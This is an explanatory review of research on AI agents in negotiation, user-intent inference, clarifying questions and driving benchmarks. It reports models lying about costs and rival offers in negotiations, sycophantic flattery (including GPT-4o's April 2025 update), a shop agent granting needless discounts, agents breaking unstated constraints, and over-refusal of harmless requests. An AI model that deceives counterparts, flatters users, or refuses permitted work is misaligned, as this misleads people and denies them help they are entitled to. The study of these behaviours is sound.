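Models lie more when they bargain only over price. In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) had different models negotiate with each other in scenarios from business-school courses. They used language models to judge the transcripts and checked a sample against human ratings. The overall lie rate was about 11% for Grok 4 and about 40% for Gemini 3 Pro. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate was 23% when there were several issues to trade and 50% when there was only a price. The researchers suggest that price bargaining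 relies more on claims that the other side can't check, such as costs and rival quotes.

Lying was associated with slightly better results. When the gap between a model's lie rate and its opponent's was one standard deviation larger, the model took about 1.9 percentage points more of the gains. This doesn't show that lying helped, since models that lie more may also bargain harder. The result doesn't directly conflict with the earlier finding that deceptive agents did worse, because that finding came from models playing against themselves, with the liar also knowing more than its opponent.

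### Checking a claim against known facts

Two conversations in *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, November 2026) suggest that spotting a false claim depends partly on what the listener already knows. The researchers gave ten models different amounts of information about each other's values and costs. More information did not always increase the models' combined gains. When two copies of a model traded goods, telling each copy the other's exact values instead of a ranking of its preferences raised Claude Sonnet 5's combined gains from 72% to 86% of the maximum, but lowered GPT-6 Sol's from 98% to 91%.

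In one conversation, two copies of GPT-5.1 knew each other's exact values. One made a counteroffer that raised its own share of the gains from 27% to 93% and called it "more balanced". The other objected, and they reached a more even deal.

In the second conversation, each side knew only its own limit. A GPT-5.1 buyer could pay up to 26.6 for an item that cost a Claude Sonnet 5 seller 22.4. The buyer offered 25, and the seller replied that this was below its cost, although it correctly calculated a profit of 2.6 in its private explanation. The buyer then wrote privately that the seller's cost was "likely somewhat above 25" and offered 26. The seller refused again with the same false claim, giving up a profit of 3.6, and both sides ended up with nothing.

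The buyer could not have known the claim was false, but it could have considered how often sellers with lower costs make the same claim. Erdogan and colleagues present these conversations as illustrations and do not measure how often models challenge or accept false claims. They also caution that the second example doesn't prove the claim influenced the buyer.

### Knowing without acting

An agent may not benefit from knowing its counterpart's priorities, even when that knowledge is accurate. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* by giving agents true information, so the agents didn't have to spot lies. Two copies of Qwen3-235B negotiated a car purchase with ten terms, including price, delivery and warranty. In some negotiations, one or both received a ranked list of the other's priorities. The researchers ran 100 negotiations under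 each condition and repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1.

The agents took in the information. By the middle of the negotiation, informed buyers identified the seller's main priorities in their private reasoning with an accuracy above 0.7. But when only the seller was informed, the seller's average result fell from 0.446 to 0.402 and the buyer's rose from 0.650 to 0.719, on a scale from 0 (the worst acceptable deal) to 1 (the ideal one). The seller's loss could be due to chance, but the buyer's gain probably isn't. Informing only the buyer made little difference to either side.

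When agents conceded something they believed the other side wanted, they usually got little or nothing on their own priorities in return. A seller who learned that the buyer cared about the warranty might improve it without asking for a higher price. The final price also depended much more on the first price mentioned than on how much either side cared about price.

Cosentino and colleagues then required agents to write down, before each offer, what they would give and what they would ask for. This did not bring deals measurably closer to the best available. The failure rate among informed agents rose from 13% to 20%, but that difference may be noise, since two sets of negotiations under the same conditions, without shared information or written plans, had failure rates of 5% and 13%.

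In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), language models negotiated repeatedly in groups that could contain a hidden adversary, and rated each other's trustworthiness after every game. Their ratings became accurate, but without further guidance the agents did not do significantly better than agents that kept no ratings.

Agents that know the other side's limit can use it in a simpler game. Erdogan and colleagues tested a version in which one side named a price and the other could only accept or refuse. When the seller went first, telling it the buyer's exact limit raised its average gain for all ten models, compared with telling both sides only that a deal was possible. When the buyer went first, the same information left the seller's gain unchanged or lower for nine of the ten, as an agent that can only accept or refuse has little use for the other side's limit. The weak results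 in longer negotiations may therefore reflect difficulty in planning a series of offers rather than a general inability to use information.

Some agents acted against their own written conclusions. In 13 of 270 negotiations in the November study, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept a deal that would lose it money. In 11 of those cases, it recommended refusing in its private explanation. One buyer accepted a price of 55 for an item worth 41.4 to it, then worked out that the gain was negative and wrote "reject instead".

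The format may have contributed, because the instructions asked for the decision before the explanation, so the model may have decided before doing the sum. For the same reason, the GPT-5.1 buyer's note about the seller's cost could be a justification for an offer it had already chosen.

A check outside the model blocked all 13 deals. Such a check is even more important for weaker models. In Liang and Xu's experiment, the least capable models were told to refuse contracts that would lose them money, but 19.2% of negotiations between them ended in a contract that lost money for one side, compared with none for the most capable models. A seller could set a £9,200 minimum in ordinary software, so that the program could not accept less, whatever it was told about a rival dealer. The minimum would not help the program judge whether to hold out for £9,400.

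### Newer models and human counterparts

Results for particular models go out of date within months. The May study of grocery sales tested GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, and by November Erdogan and colleagues were testing GPT-6 Sol and Opus 5.5. Some weaknesses, such as accepting unprofitable contracts, seem to fade as models improve, but deception may become more common. Liang and Xu's coder found that buyers misrepresented their demand in 4.5% of turns for the least capable models and 11.1% for the most capable.

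Most of these experiments also pair models with models, and people bargain differently. *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compared pairs of people with pairs of models in the same house sale, where the seller would accept at least $225,000 and the buyer would pay up to $235,000. People typically settled on $230,000, while pairs of GPT-4.1-mini or GPT-4o-mini agents settled on $225,000. Some model sellers revealed their minimum early despite instructions not to. o4-mini invented alternative offers 7% of the time, compared with 3% for people. All four models in the study were small, and none bargained with a person.

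Safeguards that work on people may also fail on models. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) simulated markets in which an expert, such as a garage, both decides what a customer needs and sells it. In earlier experiments with people, letting customers verify what they received made the market much more efficient, and reputations consistently reduced overcharging. With language models, verification did not consistently improve the market, and the effect of reputation depended on the conditions. Model sellers tended to cheat almost always or almost never, whereas fraud among people was common but far from universal.

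Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5 negotiate to buy a property from students who were finishing a negotiation course at an elite American business school. GPT-5 took 60% of the gains on average, and 92% of the sessions ended in a deal. People walked away much more often from Lewis and colleagues' strongest program in 2017. In a job negotiation with several issues, the students took 54%, but the difference from GPT-5's share could be due to chance.

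GPT-5 got better deals than the students on average in the property sales, despite any bluffs they made about their lowest price. But the researchers did not measure whether GPT-5 believed what the students told it, so bluffs could still have worked in some sales.

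## How do assistants work out what a user means, and when do they believe too much?

Unlike the van buyer, who was bluffing, the user with the full laptop is sincere, but her request still doesn't settle what she wants. "Delete last year's photographs" leaves open whether pictures in a shared family album count, and whether the assistant should first check that copies exist. She may have typed the wrong year, and she may not know how much she would mind losing the pictures until she sees a list of them. An assistant that believes everything she says could still delete pictures she would regret losing.

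### What a request leaves out

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, measured how much different kinds of unclear or missing information matter. They wrote seven versions of each of 48 computer tasks, such as setting file permissions or compiling a sales report. One version gave the agent everything it needed. The others made the goal, the context (such as which data source to use) or the constraints (such as which files are off limits) ambiguous or missing. Five language models attempted every version three times in each of four harnesses (the software that supplies a model with context and tools).

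| Information in the request | Runs that finished the task | Runs that finished it within the constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 76.5% |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 25.0% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 12.5% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 27.8% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 19.4% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 33.7% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 0.0% |

When the goal was missing, agents seldom finished, which a user would notice. When the context was unclear, they still usually failed, even though they processed about 62% more text than with complete information, possibly because they were comparing data sources. When the constraints were missing, they finished as often as usual, but every finished run broke a rule, which a user might not discover until much later.

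The zero doesn't show that the agents had poor judgement, because Huang and colleagues scored every version against the same constraints, including ones the agent had never seen. An agent that opens a file nobody has told it to avoid may be careless, or may reasonably assume that the file is there to use. But real users leave out rules too, and the damage is the same whether the agent was careless or reasonable.

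Models that did well on clear tasks did not reliably do well on unclear ones. Of the five models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded most often with complete information, but ranked fourth and fifth on average across the other versions. Some failures may reflect caution, because an agent that stopped to ask a question received no reply.

Assistants that search the web and write reports have a similar weakness. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) tested three of them on vague questions and warns that they may return a well-referenced answer to a broader or different question than the user meant, usually without mentioning that anything was missing. The references make the answer look reliable, but they support it only as an answer to the question the assistant chose.

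### Finding requirements that nobody mentioned

An agent can discover some unstated requirements by checking its environment before it acts. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tests agents on 205 simulated phone tasks built around such requirements. In one, a user wants to connect a colleague's wireless earphones so they can listen to a podcast with one earphone each. The phone is playing in stereo with the balance set well to the right, so one listener would hear very little. The agent passes only if it also switches to mono, centres the balance and restarts the podcast, which pauses when the phone switches to mono. Another request, "Delete old documents to free up space", resembles the laptop user's and implicitly excludes active projects and files with no backup.

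The best of 16 models, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3% of the tasks. Tasks typically had three to five requirements, and the model met an average of 72.7% of them per task. If it met each requirement independently with that probability, it would meet every requirement in a four-requirement task only 28% of the time. Its misses must therefore cluster, either because it tends to understand a whole situation or miss several things at once, or because some tasks are much harder than others.

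The success rate on everyday requests is likely to differ from 48.3%, because the tested agents could not ask questions and Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept only tasks that at least one leading model failed and at least one passed. Newer models have since replaced the ones they tested, but newer models didn't always do better in their tests. GPT-5 passed 44.9% of the tasks, while its successor GPT-5.1 passed only 20.5%.

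They also examined 156 partial failures in which the agent could have found what it needed. Agents often acted without checking the user's calendar or current settings, or turned on a feature but not the settings it depended on. Some changed a setting without considering whether the change should be temporary.

*AURA* (2026) tested whether an agent does better if it explicitly infers the need behind a question. Someone who asks where a colleague is, for example, may really want to know whether the colleague is free. On 100 questions written to hide such a need, literal answers scored 0.223 out of 1 for addressing it. An ordinary tool-using agent scored 0.733, and one that also inferred the user's intent scored 0.804. The ordinary agent therefore accounted for most of the improvement over literal answers. Inferring intent helped most with hidden questions about availability, where it raised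 the score by 0.29.

A user's history can supply some of the missing details. *iPrefBench* (2026) gives the example of a restaurant booking. Past reservations may show where the user likes to eat, but the agent has to ask how many people are coming.

### Keeping a list of possible goals

The CLIPS assistant could check every possible goal because its main puzzles had only four gems, but a user talking freely could want almost anything. *Open-Universe Assistance Games* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) extends the assistance game, a mathematical model in which a person and an agent both score points when the person's goals are met, but only the person knows the goals. Earlier versions needed a designer to list the possible goals in advance, but in this one the number of goals is unknown and can change during the conversation. A person who starts with "buy cake ingredients" may refine that to a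 vanilla cake for 12 and add "don't buy dairy".

Their program, GOOD, uses a language model to propose sets of goals that fit the conversation, discard unlikely sets and rank the rest. *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version, in which the language model plays a person with each goal in turn. The probability that this person would say what the user said is the likelihood in Bayes' rule.

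The earlier version also includes an option for a person with no specified goal, which lets it detect when its list of goals is incomplete. Suppose, in an invented example, that the list contains "wants cocoa" and "wants noodles", all three options start out equally likely, and the user asks for something refreshing. The language model gives those words a probability of 0.001 from someone who wants cocoa, 0.0005 from someone who wants noodles and 0.004 from someone with no specified goal. The option with no specified goal then has a probability of 73%, so the program proposes new goals. If it adds "wants iced tea", with a likelihood of 0.02, that goal has a probability of 78%. Without the extra option, the program would have inferred that the user probably wanted cocoa.

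The later version can instead compare sets of goals in pairs, with the language model judging which set is more likely. A clear win counts double. The program acts on a set once its estimated win rate reaches 85% and the estimate is precise enough. Three clear wins and no losses satisfy both conditions. But a high win rate shows only that a set is better than the others on the list, so a wrong set can still win if all the others are wrong too.

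In tests with small OpenAI models, GOOD beat an agent that worked directly from the full conversation. Human raters gave the version with pairwise comparisons 75% for its grocery baskets, compared with 65% for the other agent. For actions as a household robot, the scores were 63% and 44%. In the full set of robot tests, it took more than three times as long. The users were simulated and had detailed profiles, with traits such as a nut allergy and a fondness for lemon cake, so the tests provide little evidence about people who don't yet know what they want. Users can also read and correct an explicit list, although Ma and colleagues did not test whether they would.

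### When the user is still deciding

*When to Act, When to Wait* (Qian, Huang and colleagues, 2025) simulated users who work out what they want as they talk. GPT-4o-mini played the user and wrote private thoughts alongside each message. Four different models were tested as the assistant, which never saw those thoughts. The simulation, called STORM, produced 4,800 conversations. The researchers varied how much of the user's profile was marked as unknown and whether the assistant could see the profile.

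Qian and colleagues report that leaving 40% to 60% of a profile unknown sometimes worked better than specifying all of it, and suggest that gaps discourage an assistant from making assumptions. The evidence is thin and comes mainly from Claude 3.7 Sonnet working without the profile. Users' average satisfaction was 0.92 out of 1 with 60% unknown and 0.83 with nothing unknown, but only 0.78 with 40% unknown and 0.80 with 80% unknown. They explain the peak at 60% by saying that Claude's replies made users' thinking clearer, but Claude's score for clarifying users' intentions was lowest at 60%.

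Llama 3.3 70B was the best of the four models at helping users clarify what they wanted, at every level of uncertainty. Without access to profiles, it also satisfied them least. These users were simulated, but real users may also be satisfied with an answer while still confused about what they need.

### Telling users what they want to hear

An assistant trained to satisfy users may learn to agree with them instead of helping them. Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Truth bias means judging most statements to be true, regardless of how many actually are. An assistant can be sycophantic without truth bias, by agreeing with a claim it has correctly judged to be false.

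In 2025 Myra Cheng and colleagues compared how 11 language models and human respondents reacted to people's accounts of their own behaviour. The models endorsed the person's actions about 50% more often than the humans did, even when the account mentioned deception or manipulation. In experiments with 1,604 participants, talking to a sycophantic model made people more certain they were right and less willing to resolve a quarrel. Participants also rated the sycophantic model's answers more highly.

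Giving way when a user objects isn't always a fault. Aaron Fanous and colleagues, also in 2025, found what they called sycophancy in 58% of cases where a user challenged a model's answer to a mathematical or medical question. In about three-quarters of those cases, the model changed a wrong answer to a right one. In the rest, which made up 15% of all cases, it did harm by abandoning a right answer.

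Measurements of truth bias depend heavily on the setting. In 2025 Emilio Barkett and colleagues collected 4,800 judgements of honesty from eight models. Models designed to reason at length had less truth bias than the others but still more than people. In the same year, David Markowitz and Timothy Levine found the opposite bias when a model judged interrogations. It correctly identified 85.8% of the lies but only 19.5% of the truthful statements, calling the other 80.5% lies. Its verdict of "lie" was therefore almost worthless as evidence, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.07 (85.8 ÷ 80.5). Outside interrogations, the model leaned towards belief.

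The best-known case of sycophancy began on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. The company said it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the influence of other rewards that had limited sycophancy. Automated tests and a trial with a small share of users had both looked good. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update.

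A thumbs-up is evidence that a user liked an answer, but the answer may not have helped them. Training on such feedback can also teach a model to manipulate people, which is more serious than flattery.

### A shopkeeper that gave discounts

Eagerness to please does more harm when an agent's customers are not its principals. In the spring of 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. In the experiment, called Project Vend, the agent chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over a workplace messaging service.

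Customers talked the agent into many discount codes, and some persuaded it to lower prices it had already quoted. It gave away some goods, including a tungsten cube. It also offered Anthropic employees 25% off. When one of them pointed out that nearly all its customers were Anthropic employees, the agent announced a plan to end the discounts. It was offering them again within days, and the shop lost money.

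The customers who received the staff discount really did work for Anthropic, so detecting lies would not have prevented it. The agent's mistake was to treat a true claim as a reason to charge less. Anthropic suggested that training as a helpful assistant had made the model too willing to grant requests. A customer who asks a shopkeeper for a discount is starting a negotiation, not giving an instruction as a principal would.

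In a second phase, which Anthropic reported in December 2025, newer models ran the business better. Discounts fell by about 80% after the company added a second agent as manager, although the manager approved requests for leniency about eight times as often as it refused them. Fixed procedures also helped. For example, the shopkeeper had to research a product's cost and delivery time before quoting a price.

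### Claims that an assistant cannot check

A user may tell an assistant that she is a pharmacist or that she needs information for research. In a chat window, the assistant usually can't check this, but it can consider how plausible the claim is, what harm would follow if it were false, and who would be responsible.

A user's claim to be a pharmacist is more plausible on a pharmacy's internal system than on a public website, because a larger share of the system's users are pharmacists. The claim itself may add little evidence, since anyone who wanted the same information could make it. An assistant should also consider whether the claim fits the rest of the conversation. It is less believable if the user doesn't recognise the name of a common medicine.

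Often the assistant doesn't need to know whether a user who says she is a pharmacist is telling the truth. If she asks whether two common medicines are safe to take together, the answer is as useful to a patient as to a pharmacist. But suppose she asks a clinic's assistant for another person's prescription record. If giving the record to an impostor would do 100 times as much harm as helping a real pharmacist would do good, the assistant should release it only if it is more than 99% sure she is a pharmacist. Her word alone can't justify that much confidence, but the clinic's login system might.

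Many people send an assistant similar messages, so its response to one works as a policy for all of them. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave, recommends imagining everyone who might plausibly send a given message and choosing the best response overall. Claude should refuse some requests even if only one sender in a million could use the answer to do harm, but it can grant others even if most senders have bad intentions, because the potential harm is so small.

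A user who lies to get help takes on some responsibility for what follows, as OpenAI argued in May 2024 in the first version of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. This is a good reason not to interrogate users when a lie would mainly hurt the person telling it, but it is a weaker defence when the harm falls on somebody else, such as the patient whose record the assistant released. Askell and colleagues also consider how directly Claude would contribute to a harm, which makes handing over the record worse than explaining in general terms what such records contain.

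### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

OpenAI published a new version of the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists faithfulness to human intent first among five core values. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage that warns against following instructions only literally, and also against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model should consider how users might respond to consequences they have overlooked, but should not treat its prediction of what they will decide as a decision they have already made. The laptop user's assistant should therefore tell her about the old installers and let her choose.

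Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection on how conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's understanding of what people want. In Mowshowitz's summary, the model should use a person's history without generalising too far from it or letting it override the details of the current request. If the laptop user has always kept her photographs, her assistant could mention that but could not refuse to delete them because of it.

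Claude's constitution, by Askell and colleagues, similarly asks Claude to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally, to consider underlying goals and unstated standards, and to respect people's right to make their own decisions.

The documents differ more in approach. Mowshowitz describes the Model Spec as a set of rules for action and the constitution as an attempt to shape character. Rules are easier to test, but they give less help in situations nobody foresaw. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the Spec's new examples are too obvious to show what to do in a hard case. The new version of the Spec lets users override its principle about controlling and communicating side effects, which they previously could not do. A user could therefore tell an agent to stop reporting the side effects of a clean-up, including ones she might have wanted to know about.

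Both documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, but the models don't always behave that way. Anthropic accepts that Claude might not always live up to the constitution. OpenAI says its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec (Cornelißen, 2026, *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*). In OpenAI's tests, which predate the October version, GPT-4o complied with the Spec 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%.

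### The cost of doubting honest users

Over-refusal means declining harmless requests, often because they resemble dangerous ones. An assistant that reacted only to alarming words might refuse to explain how to kill a frozen program on a laptop. In 2024 Justin Cui and colleagues measured over-refusal with 80,000 harmless requests written to look risky. Models that refused harmful requests more often also tended to refuse harmless ones more often, with a rank correlation of nearly 0.9. A model can therefore score well at rejecting harmful requests partly because it refuses so many requests overall.

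Better detection can weaken this trade-off. In early 2025 Anthropic described filters that screen both users' requests and Claude's answers. An early version refused far too many harmless requests. An improved version blocked more than 95% of attempts to obtain dangerous information in automated tests. It raised the refusal rate in a sample of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, an increase too small to distinguish from chance.

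When nearly all users are honest, even a low rate of wrongful refusals affects many people. Suppose one request in 10,000 is malicious, and a filter stops 95% of those and wrongly refuses 0.38% of the others. In a million requests, it stops 95 of the 100 malicious ones and refuses about 3,800 harmless ones, or 40 for every malicious request it stops. Refusing that many harmless requests is reasonable to prevent help with a biological weapon, but not to prevent a rude poem.

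An overcautious assistant also fails some users more often than others, such as nurses, security researchers and crime novelists, because they ask about dangerous subjects more than most people do. It can reduce this harm by refusing only the part of a request that depends on the doubtful claim. For example, the clinic's assistant can withhold the patient's record until the pharmacist logs in, but still tell her whether the two medicines are safe together.

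## Should an agent wait, test or ask when intent is unclear?

The user with the full laptop keeps last year's photographs in one of two folders, and her assistant is 80% sure which one she wants to delete. Suppose that, in units of trouble to her, deleting the wrong folder is a loss of 50 and answering a question is a loss of 2. If the assistant acts now, the expected loss is 0.2 × 50 = 10. If it asks and she answers correctly, the loss is 2, so asking reduces the expected loss by 8.

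The value of information is how much better an agent can expect to do by choosing after it learns something instead of before:

value of a question = expected result of the best action after the answer − expected result of the best action now

Her answer is worth 10 and costs 2. An answer that could not change what the assistant does is worth nothing.

With these losses, the assistant should ask whenever its chance of a mistake is above 2 ÷ 50, or 4%. If the photographs were irreplaceable and a mistake meant a loss of 500, it should ask above 0.4%. The assistant can also reduce the loss from a mistake, for example by copying the folder to a backup drive first. If that lowers the loss from a wrong deletion from 50 to 5, the expected loss from acting is 1, and the question is no longer worth her time.

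Users also give wrong answers, because they misread the question or misremember what is in a folder. If a user names the wrong folder with probability e, an assistant that follows her answer has an expected loss of 2 + 50e, where the 2 is the loss from asking. This is lower than the expected loss of 10 from acting on its first guess only if e is below 16%. If e is between 16% and 20%, her answer still helps, but by less than the loss from asking. If e is above 20%, the assistant would do better to keep its first guess whatever she says.

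*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) turns this rule into a procedure for language models. The model lists what the user might want, assigns each possibility a probability, and proposes several multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions. For each question, it simulates the possible answers and estimates how much they would improve its final choice. It subtracts a penalty for asking from each estimate, then asks the question with the highest result, or acts if no result is above zero.

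The usual alternative is to keep asking until the model's confidence passes a threshold, which doesn't account for how much is at stake. In one of Dong and colleagues' tests, identifying an animal was worth 1 point and diagnosing a disease was worth 10, so the same doubt justified more questions for the diagnosis. Across guessing games, flight choices and online shopping, their method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. Someone still has to set the penalties for asking a question and for making a mistake, and the method relies on the model's own estimates of its uncertainty. It also considers only the next question, so it can miss one that is useful only with a follow-up.

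### What a car can do instead of asking

A self-driving car can rarely ask other drivers what they intend, but it can often plan to learn more before it has to decide. One method is contingency planning, in which the car chooses a first move that works for every likely intent and prepares a different continuation for each.

Suppose a car is 30 metres from a junction, travelling at 10 metres per second, and cannot tell whether another car will give way. If it can brake at 5 metres per second squared, it needs 10 metres to stop, so it can watch for 2 seconds before deciding whether to brake. If it slows to 5 metres per second, it needs only 2.5 metres to stop and can watch for about 5.5 seconds. Slowing down wastes about 3 seconds if the other driver does give way. Planning only for the other driver's more likely intent would save that time, but the car might arrive too fast to stop. If it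 planned only for the worst case, it would stop every time, even when the other driver was giving way.

An assistant can do the same by leaving the irreversible step until last. Listing both folders, measuring their sizes and checking for backups are useful whichever folder the user meant.

A car can also probe, making a small movement to learn from how a person responds. *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) describes a simulated car programmed to find out whether a human driver was attentive or distracted. The car predicted how each type of driver would respond to its possible movements, then favoured the movements that would reduce its uncertainty most.

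In an invented example, the car's estimate gives a driver equal chances of being attentive or distracted, which is one bit of uncertainty. If the car stays in its lane, 10% of attentive drivers and 5% of distracted ones slow down anyway, so watching removes less than 0.01 bits of uncertainty on average. If the car nudges towards the driver's lane, 80% of attentive drivers slow down but only 10% of distracted ones do. A driver who slows is then 89% likely to be attentive, compared with 18% for one who doesn't, so nudging removes 0.4 bits on average.

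Sadigh and colleagues' car estimated human drivers' attention more accurately when it probed them than when it only watched. It nudged into the next lane, braked in front of a following driver and inched into a junction, though nobody had programmed those tactics by hand. Eight people aged 21 to 26 drove in a two-dimensional simulator with the car, sometimes attentively and sometimes while playing a game on a phone.

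The car most needs to identify distracted drivers, but they are also the least able to avoid a collision during the test. The simulated car therefore balanced information against safety, braking less or backing away when the driver seemed distracted. The researchers set that balance by experiment and did not test whether people would accept being probed. They also warn that probing might make a defensive driver aggressive, in which case the car would be measuring a reaction it had caused.

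An agent that probes a driver's intent can also reveal its own. In a lane-merging example from *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* (2026), a car is at first unsure whether a driver is aggressive, neutral or cooperative. Its probe initially makes "aggressive" seem more likely, but the driver then changes speed, and the car eventually concludes that the driver is cooperative. The driver may have made room only because the probe showed that the car was trying to merge. *Pride and Prejudice* (2026) therefore treats a lane change as communication in both directions.

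The van seller's offer of early collection for an extra £150 also tests whether the buyer really needs the van this week.

### Waiting for a commitment

If an early movement could be a bluff, the safest evidence is an act that is hard to reverse. Suppose half of the drivers at a junction will give way. Of those who will, 90% brake early, but so do 60% of the drivers who plan to go first, because some are bluffing. Seeing a driver brake early therefore raises the chance that they will give way from 50% to only 60%. If 80% of drivers who give way come to a complete stop, compared with 1% of the others, seeing a complete stop raises that chance to 99%.

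*Self-Driving Negotiator* (Kumar, 2026) tested whether language models wait for this kind of evidence. The benchmark describes a traffic scene in text, and the model chooses a manoeuvre and an acceleration every half-second or so. It has three scenarios. At a junction, another car either gives way or drives through. At a crossing, a pedestrian either crosses or feints, lurching towards the road and stopping short. At a slip road, a car in the main lane either makes room or doesn't.

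The simulator picks the other party's intent at random and hides it from the model, which sees only positions, speeds, recent movements and earlier messages. Scores depend on whether the model's car gets through safely, not on the explanation the model writes. The model can't score well by always going, because it would hit any party that doesn't give way, or by always stopping, because it would never get through.

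Kumar ran six models through 200 episodes of each scenario. The figures are the share of episodes that ended in success.

| Driver | Junction | Pedestrian | Merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.96 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.92 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.98 | 0.17 | 0.52 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.39 |
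| Always goes | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Scripted expert | 0.89 or 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

DeepSeek-V3.2 did best at the junction. It did worst with pedestrians, mostly because it stalled, running out of time in 65% of those episodes. In one, it braked for a feint and then kept creeping forward without getting past. The much smaller Llama 3.2 3B scored 0.62, but that is no evidence that it understood pedestrians, since a car that always goes scores 0.61.

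Recognising intent was not always enough to succeed. At the junction, Mistral Small chose the right manoeuvre for the other driver's intent 92% of the time but succeeded in only 58% of episodes. In the merge, every model did worse than a car that always goes. The scripted expert slowed down and merged behind any car that would not make room.

Kumar first tried to make the scenarios harder by adding random errors to the behaviour that the models saw. This had no effect on DeepSeek-V3.2, because a model can average out such errors over several turns. Kumar then changed when the useful information appeared. In one harder version of the junction, both kinds of driver behave identically until the model's car is close. In the hardest version, a driver who plans to go first also feints by braking gently, then drives on as soon as the model's car starts to go.

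With feints, Qwen3-30B's score fell from 0.90 to 0.40 and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 0.90 to 0.60, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's stayed near 1.00. Kumar concludes that Gemini waited for a commitment while the other two followed the first cue. The two starting scores of 0.90 probably come from separate runs, since the main results list 0.83 and 0.98.

Gemini's tendency to wait didn't carry over to pedestrians, where the model scored 0.49. Waiting for someone to commit works only if they eventually do, and a pedestrian who has feinted may stay at the kerb. But the car can treat the delay as evidence that the pedestrian won't cross. Suppose half of the pedestrians who lurch towards the road mean to cross, and in each two-second period 90% of those still waiting to cross step into the lane. The chance that a pedestrian still at the kerb means to cross is then 9% after two seconds and 1% after four. By then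 the car can move off slowly, ready to stop.

The benchmark is the work of one author, and it tests reasoning about a written description, so the models don't have to perceive the road. The other road users follow scripts, and the models are well behind the best available in late 2026. The paper gives two scores for its scripted expert at the junction, 0.89 and 1.00. If the lower one is right, three models beat the expert there. A car that always stops still collides in 52% of junction episodes, so caution may be riskier in the simulator than at a real junction.

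### Do assistants ask useful questions?

An assistant can ask, but many of its questions reveal little. *UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) had models plan trips for a simulated user who revealed preferences only gradually and indirectly. For example, a user who wanted a direct flight might mention a packed schedule. On average, the models' answers satisfied every preference only 20% of the time.

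When the models could recommend only one option for each part of the trip, none uncovered more than 26.3% of the preferences by asking. Between 24% and 29% of the messages that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 sent to the user successfully probed for a preference. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) suggests this is because models fall back on safe, generic questions unless their training rewards them for reducing uncertainty. A specific question such as "Do you want to keep the pictures in the shared album?" is more likely to prevent a mistake than "Is there anything else I should know?"

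GPT-4o's score rose from 0.33 to 0.71 when it could recommend several options, although it uncovered fewer preferences. The score counted only the best recommendation, so a model could do well by covering several possibilities. A short list is a reasonable way to leave a choice open, but the score leaves out the user's effort in choosing from it.

Training can make assistants ask more questions. Most training rewards a model for its next reply, and a confident guess usually looks more helpful than a question. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) instead simulated how the conversation might continue after each reply and rewarded the model for how well the conversation turned out. In a study of 201 people writing documents with an assistant, the trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut time spent by 10.4%, compared with the same small model before this training.

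The best time to ask depends on what information is missing. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) removed information from 84 tasks and supplied it at different points while agents worked. On one set of tasks that required software tools, they measured how often agents succeeded at least once in three attempts.

| When the agent learned the missing information | Goal missing | Data source missing |
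|---|---|---|
| From the start | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| 10% of the way through | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 |

An agent with the wrong goal wastes nearly all its work, whereas one that lacks a data source can sometimes find it by exploring. The paper concludes that information supplied after the midpoint of a task does more harm than good, but its results are more mixed. In a set of code-repair tasks, agents that learned of a missing rule 90% of the way through succeeded more often than agents that never learned of it (0.68 against 0.56). Each kind of missing information had only a few test cases, so small differences could be due to chance.

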